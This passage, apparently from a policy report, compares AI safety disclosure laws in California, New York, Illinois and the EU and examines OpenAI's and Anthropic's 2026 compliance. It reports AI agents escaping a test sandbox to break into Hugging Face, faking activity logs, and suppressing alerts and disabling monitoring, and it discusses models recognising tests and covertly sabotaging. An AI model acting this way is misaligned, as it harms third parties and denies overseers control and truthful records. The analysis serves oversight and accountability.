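The final version of SB 53 also lacks an equivalent of SB 1047's signed compliance statement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators allowed 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in SB 1047, and removed requirements to disclose details of testing.

After these changes, the final version gives neither an auditor nor the public a right to see an internal-use assessment. If an auditor checked the assessments, or outside researchers could read them, the lack of the other safeguard would matter less.

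### Reasons for confidentiality, and objections

The legislature's reason, given in the bill, is that incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports may contain information that could threaten public safety, or hamper the response to an incident, if the public could read them. This is persuasive for some details. For example, a report that explains how a model evaded its monitoring could help other people reproduce the evasion.

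Business groups objected even to confidential filing. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that the state would need very strong protection against criminals and foreign governments trying to steal the summaries. They said the quarterly schedule was unnecessary and wanted the law not to require any disclosure of trade secrets or security information. They also cited the governor's expert group, which had advised that companies disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, after warning the businesses able to fix them.

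But the same group thought general details about risks could often be public without harming security. SB 53 already lets developers redact their published documents for security reasons, so the legislature could have required them to publish a redacted summary of the risks from internal use too. Defenders of the law could answer that the existence of an unreleased model may itself be a trade secret, and that redaction might leave little of the summary. This seems a good reason to delay publication but a weaker reason to keep the summary secret permanently.

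The lack of checking is a separate problem. Legislators had already removed the audits when Anthropic said in its letter that the bill applied the expert group's principle of "trust but verify" through disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions, and expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases.

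### New York moves the recipient from the attorney general to a financial regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, went through a similar change after the legislature passed it. The original text, published by the New York State Senate, required developers to publish a redacted safety plan, send that copy to the attorney general, and show the attorney general the full plan on request. Developers also had to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

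New York Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, as Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* explains. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Under the final version of New York's RAISE Act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives developers' reports instead of the attorney general (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that the frameworks and transparency reports the act requires are identical to California's. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, generally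 every three months (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). They have 72 hours to report an incident.

The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Legislators also dropped a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have held developers to a standard they hadn't written themselves.

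Unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's new office can enforce parts of the law itself and issue rules. A bill introduced in May 2026, which LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) lists as in committee, would require the office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. If the bill passed, New York could penalize developers for having weak frameworks as well as for breaking their promises.

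### Illinois auditors will see more than Illinois officials

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, and the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the required audit doesn't cover it.

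Auditors will have a right to see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of any documents the developer published with redactions. The developer can require them to read it on its premises and prohibit them from taking notes or making copies. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could leave an auditor with little evidence to support a finding that the developer later disputes.

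The auditor's report must explain any material deviation from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the methods used. The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer therefore decides what to redact. It may redact only on the same grounds as in California, which don't include avoiding embarrassment, but an official with the redacted copy can't easily tell whether it kept to those grounds.

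The next clause gives the agency and the attorney general access to the auditor's report on request, but "with redactions". A very similar clause in SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the unredacted report. Another part of the Illinois Act exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" state officials from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought that officials might sometimes have one. A developer could hand it over voluntarily, or the attorney general might obtain it in an investigation, but the Act gives officials no explicit right to it.

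Illinois's arrangement is unusual because a private auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays, has a right to see more than the state does. By contrast, NHTSA could read the parts of Zoox's exemption application that the public couldn't.

Under Illinois's payment rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. This would prevent a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the developer could still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. Illinois requires none of the Gujarat experiment's safeguards, such as random assignment and repeat measurements.

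The Act penalizes developers for false statements and missing audits, but it sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report. SB 1047 would have allowed fines on auditors as well. Good auditors may be hard to find at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack AI safety expertise, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. It suggests that firms experienced in SOC 2 work could develop the necessary skills by 2028. After the Delve allegations, a developer that wants people to believe its audit would have to choose such a firm carefully.

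An audit could still catch many problems. If a developer's framework promises a test before each release, the auditor can ask for the results and check that the test came before the release. Some developers have already shown outsiders unpublished evidence without being legally required to, as Anthropic did with the evaluation group METR. But the Illinois audit measures compliance with a framework that the developer wrote, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

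### Europe sends the full documents to the regulator

The European Union gives its regulator more safety documentation than the American states give theirs, but it promises the public less. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. By default, these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A company can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

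Under the safety and security chapter, a company must give its full framework to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, within five business days of confirming it. By the time the company puts a model on the market, it must generally also give the office a model report, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The report has to justify the company's conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable, which makes it similar to a safety case.

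Under the European code, a company publishes summaries of its safety documents only if, and only as far as, publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine its safeguards. So a developer that operates in both California and Europe will probably tell the public more because of California's law, and tell regulators more because of the European code.

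The AI Act also lets the Commission examine a model for itself, demand further documents and, if necessary, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers, and the power to impose fines, apply from August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million. The fine would be for breaking the Act, since the code is voluntary.

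The four systems compare as follows:

| Law | Document | Recipient | Redaction | Checking | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework and transparency report | Public | Developer may redact on listed grounds | No audit required | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records requests | Office reviews incident reports | $1 million per violation |
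| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same documents as in California | Public, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely follows California | No audit required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework and transparency report | Public | Developer may redact, but auditors see the full text | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit report | Developer, then the public, the emergency management agency and the attorney general | Developer may redact all copies it passes on | No second check required | $1 million, then $3 million |
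| EU AI Act and code | Framework and model report | AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary | AI Office generally gets the full text | Commission can evaluate the model, and the code usually expects outside evaluators | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue |

Latham & Watkins notes that developers with compliance programs for the California and New York laws should need only modest changes to meet most of Illinois's requirements. The similarity saves developers money, but it also means that other states' laws now have the same omissions as California's.

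### Federal review and licensed auditors

Federal review of frontier models is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a process for the government to review new models, according to Latham & Watkins. Developers may be willing to show federal officials evidence that they would never publish. But because the process is voluntary, developers don't need the officials' approval, and a company with an alarming test result could choose not to submit its model for review.

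A federal law could also displace state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that copying SB 53 into federal law would be inadequate. It wants a federal agency to have the power to set minimum standards, verify compliance and respond to emergencies.

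Illinois will let developers follow a federal rule in place of its own Act only if that rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the Act, so the voluntary review wouldn't qualify.

Some reformers want the government to license private auditors. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defense in some lawsuits over harm caused by its model, which would have given companies a reason to seek an audit. The state could have revoked the designation of an organization that certified carelessly.

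The defense would also make a certificate with lenient requirements more valuable. If developers could choose among the licensed organizations, each organization would have a reason to require less of them than its competitors do. Injured people might then find it harder to win compensation because of a certificate they had never seen.

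## OpenAI in 2026: who acted on its published safety commitments

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The group based its case on OpenAI's own published safety policy and its safety report for a new model. By November, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems and California had sued OpenAI. At each stage, different people held the evidence and had the power to act on it.

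### The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's safety report for the model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

High is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that describes which abilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do about them. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale hacking, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule it out and applied the label as a precaution.

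Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, lists what a High rating is supposed to trigger:

- tighter security controls;
- safeguards against misuse by outsiders once the model is public;
- safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or unpredictably when OpenAI uses it heavily for internal research;
- help for other organizations' cybersecurity teams.

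The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against deceptive behavior. According to Nolan's summary of the framework, these safeguards are required whenever a model has a High rating and is used heavily inside the company.

Nolan (2026) reported that month, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that OpenAI read the framework differently. The company said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the system card.

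Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release. The Midas Project made a similar point about timing. It also doubted that the model lacked autonomy, because OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own.

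The critics have the better argument on timing. OpenAI explained its promise in the same report that announced the product, which left nobody time to object. It also handled uncertainty about hacking and autonomy in opposite ways. It applied the High label because it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability. For autonomy, it relied on the model not having demonstrated the ability, while admitting that it had no definitive way to measure it and was using proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts. The system card's description of the model as suited to "long-running tasks" doesn't settle whether it could work alone, because a user can steer it during those tasks.

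The Midas Project found the apparent conflict by reading OpenAI's public framework and system card. It could not make OpenAI disclose the internal discussions behind its judgment about autonomy. The state attorney general could do that and also seek a penalty, but his office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a breach would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of a company beyond following its own plan.

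### The Hugging Face incident

In July, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, to look for the answers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI disclosed its role several days later. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had shut out the attackers days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test. The victim therefore found the problem before OpenAI, which had promised to control its models. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the public might never have heard about it.

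California had not required OpenAI to report the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

KQED had already given the likely reasons. The hack caused no known injuries or catastrophic harm, so most of SB 53's reporting categories didn't apply. The category for models that deceive their developer doesn't require an injury, but it excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. KQED took that exclusion to cover OpenAI's test.

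That reading is open to challenge, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The evaluation group METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The deception would count only if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgment. METR's findings came out in late August, so Snow may not have known about the logs when he spoke.

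The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair description of the law, but it means the office would learn little from incident reports alone. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The office might already have had a confidential summary of the risks from OpenAI's internal use of its models, but the public couldn't check whether the summary mentioned anything like this.

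State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believed that the vetoed bill would have covered the hack. He was running for Congress and had an interest in saying so, and no court ever interpreted SB 1047. Calvin made the more modest claim that SB 1047 would have given the state a head start on mandatory audits.

OpenAI let outside investigators in but limited what they could examine. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, studied 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore report what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had kept its promises about supervising them.

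### The promise to halt development

The hack revived the February complaint. Johnston pointed out that the models had clearly shown long-range autonomy, because they had reportedly operated independently for days. On OpenAI's own reading, high cyber ability combined with autonomy should have triggered the extra safeguards, and Johnston asked where those safeguards were.

Calvin and others also thought the models might have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

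Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough to meet the definition, which refers to flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models had reached the threshold. It said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

In August, OpenAI said that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached a critical cyber threshold, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it could strengthen security. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the pause. OpenAI's published commitment may therefore have influenced its conduct without a regulator forcing it to act. But outsiders could not see exactly which work had stopped. The commitment was also narrower than it sounded, because OpenAI could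 resume the work once it had specified adequate safeguards, even if it had not finished building them.

### OpenAI asks California for more regulation

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose that organization's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

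This would have addressed part of the problem, because the model reports published under SB 53 come with deployment, whereas the Hugging Face attack came from internal testing. But monitoring mainly informs the developer. Even a developer that monitored a model carefully could discover that it had broken into another company and tell nobody, unless the law also required disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for such a rule on August 3, one forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

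In 2025, OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 and told Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, made a similar argument about the amended rules, warning that the new requirements could protect OpenAI from competitors if they eventually applied to smaller developers. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only above a revenue limit, so a young startup wouldn't face them unless legislators lowered that limit.

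OpenAI asked California to strengthen the state's AI law in the final days of the legislative session. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's doubt that the changes could pass in time. They apparently did not pass, because in September Mission Local still described the stronger law only as something OpenAI's leaders had called for.

### The September complaint about missing risk tiers

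In May, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. In it, the company said it would assess each new model in four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

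The Midas Project looked for those tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the cards gave any. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had published assessments under the older Preparedness Framework, including a Critical cyber rating for Astra, and called that framework "the foundation" of its approach. It said the newer framework explained how its safety practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

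This complaint was easier to check than the February one because readers only had to look for a number, not interpret an awkward condition. OpenAI's answer is somewhat persuasive in the categories where the two policies overlap. A reader may learn as much from a detailed cyber assessment under one policy as from a tier under the other.

SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including those for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no loss-of-control assessment. OpenAI could have assessed the risk privately and failed to publish the result, or it could have made no separate assessment. The Midas Project couldn't tell which, but the attorney general could ask OpenAI.

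OpenAI's two overlapping policies also make it harder to tell what the company has bound itself to do. Nolan's articles in Fortune described the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding in February and voluntary in July. OpenAI may have changed the commitments' legal status when it published the second policy in May. A company could avoid this confusion by stating in one place which promises it considers enforceable under SB 53.

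No penalty seems to have followed from either Midas Project complaint.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The subpoena let Bonta demand records that the Midas Project could not see and that OpenAI had kept outside METR's review.

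According to Mission Local, members of Congress had also demanded key records from OpenAI, "to little avail". An individual member can ask a company for documents but can't compel it to produce them.

On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds, the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, so Bonta could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was an unlawful practice. He doesn't need to prove such a breach to win.

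Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled both its customers and the public about how it develops models:

| What OpenAI allegedly told people | What Bonta alleges |
|---|---|
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections while training and testing models |
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped |
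| Its test environments were secure enough to prevent real-world damage | It used a flawed environment that the models could exploit |

On the first allegation, KQED reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks because it wanted to measure the models' hacking ability accurately. That is a legitimate reason, but switching off the filters made monitoring and containment more important. The second allegation looks harder to answer, since OpenAI itself says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control.

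Bonta also used information that OpenAI had given his office, including an admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public had no comparable count. Bonta is the state's chief law enforcement officer, but he complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered even his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications".

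OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In its fuller statement, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organizations and its stronger safeguards. It also said it had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. These steps may show that OpenAI took the incident seriously afterward, but they don't show whether its earlier assurances were true.

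### Why California used older law

SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risks and about a developer's compliance with its framework. The Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive business practices in general, so Bonta can challenge an assurance about test security without connecting it to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The nuisance claim is broader still, because it concerns danger to the public rather than anything OpenAI wrote. Hugging Face suffered a break-in whether or not anyone there had read OpenAI's assurances. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the suit, Bonta argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

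SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each responsible defendant under the older law. The total under the older law depends heavily on whether a court counts a misleading statement as one violation or as one for each person it misled.

Money may matter less than the other remedies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky. Unlike SB 53, a court order about how OpenAI tests its models could impose a standard that the company didn't write. Bonta's claims are only allegations so far, and a judge could reject the nuisance theory or order narrower changes.

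Some of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that Bonta cited its October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research report on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. These publications helped the state hold OpenAI accountable, but a cautious company could learn from this to disclose less unless the law requires disclosure.

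### Florida's case about statements to consumers

Florida had sued first, on June 1, before the Hugging Face incident. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable when it knew of dangers to users. It also names chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant and seeks to hold him personally liable.

Many of the statements at issue are ads. OpenAI told parents on LinkedIn that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections", as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports. Other ads showed families using ChatGPT to run a farm or a tamale business. Florida objects that the ads don't disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. It also cites Altman's description of the product as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

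Florida's evidence varies in quality. It cites an international study that found errors in about 45 percent of AI chatbots' answers about world events. That finding is relevant to reliability but provides little evidence about whether the teen protections work. For its more serious claims, the state relies on a different kind of evidence, including the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. To connect such a case to an advertisement, Florida may have to show more than that the product caused harm.

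The two states' cases differ as follows:

| | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|
| Main statements | Claims about ChatGPT's safety and reliability | Assurances about how OpenAI tests and contains models |
| Audience | Parents and other users | Customers and the wider public |
| Main harm alleged | Injury to users, and violence that ChatGPT allegedly aided | A cyberattack on another company, and the risk of more |
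| Consumer law claim | Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Unfair competition |
| Other claims | Public nuisance, negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation | Public nuisance |
| Penalty sought per violation | Up to $10,000 | $2,500 against each responsible defendant |

ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists the types of claim in Florida's ten counts and notes that the state had opened a criminal investigation in April. The fraud claim recalls Cardozo's requirement that a speaker intend the words to reach the people who act on them. Florida should have little trouble showing that OpenAI meant an advertisement about teenagers to reach parents, but showing that a particular parent relied on it would be harder.

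Florida also wants the court to stop OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice, according to *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. By November, at least eight states were suing over harm from ChatGPT. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it.

Both states could start from what OpenAI had told the public, as the Justice Department did with Toyota, so neither needed a safety certificate or a confidential report to bring its case.

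### The dismissed researchers and the new safety cases

Employees can see evidence that outsiders can't, but they may risk their jobs by discussing it. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

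OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers it fired broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

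Both sides could be partly right. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator may still share something without permission, and a company can use a real confidentiality rule to punish employees for unwelcome candor. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policies to judge how far each side is right. SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is correct, because its protection for employees who report dangers doesn't mention private evaluators.

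A month later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described changes to its internal controls. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also introduced safety cases, and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

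The company's own reviewers would naturally be the first to read these safety cases. Under the European code, which OpenAI signed, the AI Office should receive a report with a similar justification by the time a model goes on the market, but staff could have been using the model long before then. From 2028, auditors in Illinois could ask to see a safety case if they reasonably need it to check compliance.

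California's SB 53 doesn't require safety cases. If OpenAI promises them in the framework it publishes under that law, the state could penalize it for skipping one. If OpenAI keeps them as an internal practice, Attorney General Rob Bonta would probably need another subpoena to read one, and he is already in court over OpenAI's responses to his earlier subpoenas.

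## Anthropic: what an outside reviewer, investors and the public receive

OpenAI limited what METR could examine after the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic has since given METR much wider access. It has also had to describe its risks to investors because it plans to sell shares to the public. So METR, investors and everyone else have received different accounts of the same models.

### Anthropic's claim about misalignment

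Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, concludes that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by planting flaws in code it writes for the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had previously rated this risk "very low" and raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

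The report covers Model 2, an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public model. California's SB 53 would have let the company disclose its assessment of an unreleased model only in a confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services, so the public learned more about Model 2 than the law required.

The main steps of Anthropic's argument are roughly these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to do serious damage without anyone noticing.
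- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- It is very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned in all situations and that Anthropic has missed it.
- Misalignment that appears only in particular situations is also unlikely to do much harm.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm that remained possible.

Anthropic gives four kinds of evidence for the third step: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It claims only that each kind makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

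The strength of the combined evidence depends on whether all of it could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each kind of evidence divides those odds by three. Four independent kinds would reduce the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1 percent. But if a misaligned model could recognize tests and behave well in all of them, the four kinds together might be worth little more than one, which would leave the probability near 25 percent. Anthropic says in the report's list of limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

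The company also had Claude, its own model, review the assessment. That may have caught mistakes, but Claude is the thing under assessment.

### The terms of METR's review

METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR did not change its conclusions after hearing the company's feedback.

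METR had sometimes been given better access. For a March review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received passages missing from the public version and got answers to its questions (METR, 2026). The October reviewers had to judge any doubtful points from the text.

Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can no longer veto what they publish, but it can still require redactions.

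### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR's best guess was that Anthropic had judged the level of risk correctly. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

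In effect, METR accepted the first step of the argument and doubted that the rest could replace it. This matters because the first step will weaken as models improve, so a company that relies on its models being too weak to cause a catastrophe has to keep showing that they still are. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone kept doubling every four months or so, it would have grown by about 70 percent between mid-July, when the models under review were current, and October 20, when METR's opinion of them became public.

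METR also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This can happen even when a company is honest. In a hypothetical case, a developer's monitoring catches 16 of 20 sabotage attempts in testing, and the developer redacts three of the four misses because describing them would show people how to evade the monitoring. The public sees a catch rate of 94 percent (16 of 17), while the reviewer sees 80 percent.

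The examples most worth hiding for security are often failures, so readers should expect a redacted report to look better than the full results would. The developer in the example could correct much of this by publishing the totals, which would help an attacker very little.

### What METR can do with what it knows

METR can't fine Anthropic or stop it from using a model. It influences Anthropic mostly through persuasion and publicity, and both have had some effect. After reviewing an earlier report on the risks of automating AI research, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version along lines METR had seen in advance. It published both its original review and an updated one.

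METR's involvement also helped uncover an incident. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude got into outsiders' real systems. A contractor's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its search missed some transcripts, which it noticed only while assembling material for METR in August. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

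METR can say less about evidence that Anthropic considers confidential. In November, Anthropic published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep competitors from using its confidential information to speed up their own work.

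Under the new terms, METR could at least tell readers that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are relying on METR's judgment, but they can't check it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

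The same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic writes that threshold itself and had changed it since its previous risk report.

Anthropic generally responds to complaints about secrecy by saying that some safety information would help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details, such as how much computing power it uses. It gives evaluators deep access so that they can publish "reasoned conclusions" when they can't publish all the evidence. This is a good argument for having an outside reviewer, but protecting a lead over competitors is a weaker reason to keep evidence from the public than preventing an attack. A regulator could also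 read the material without passing it to a competitor.

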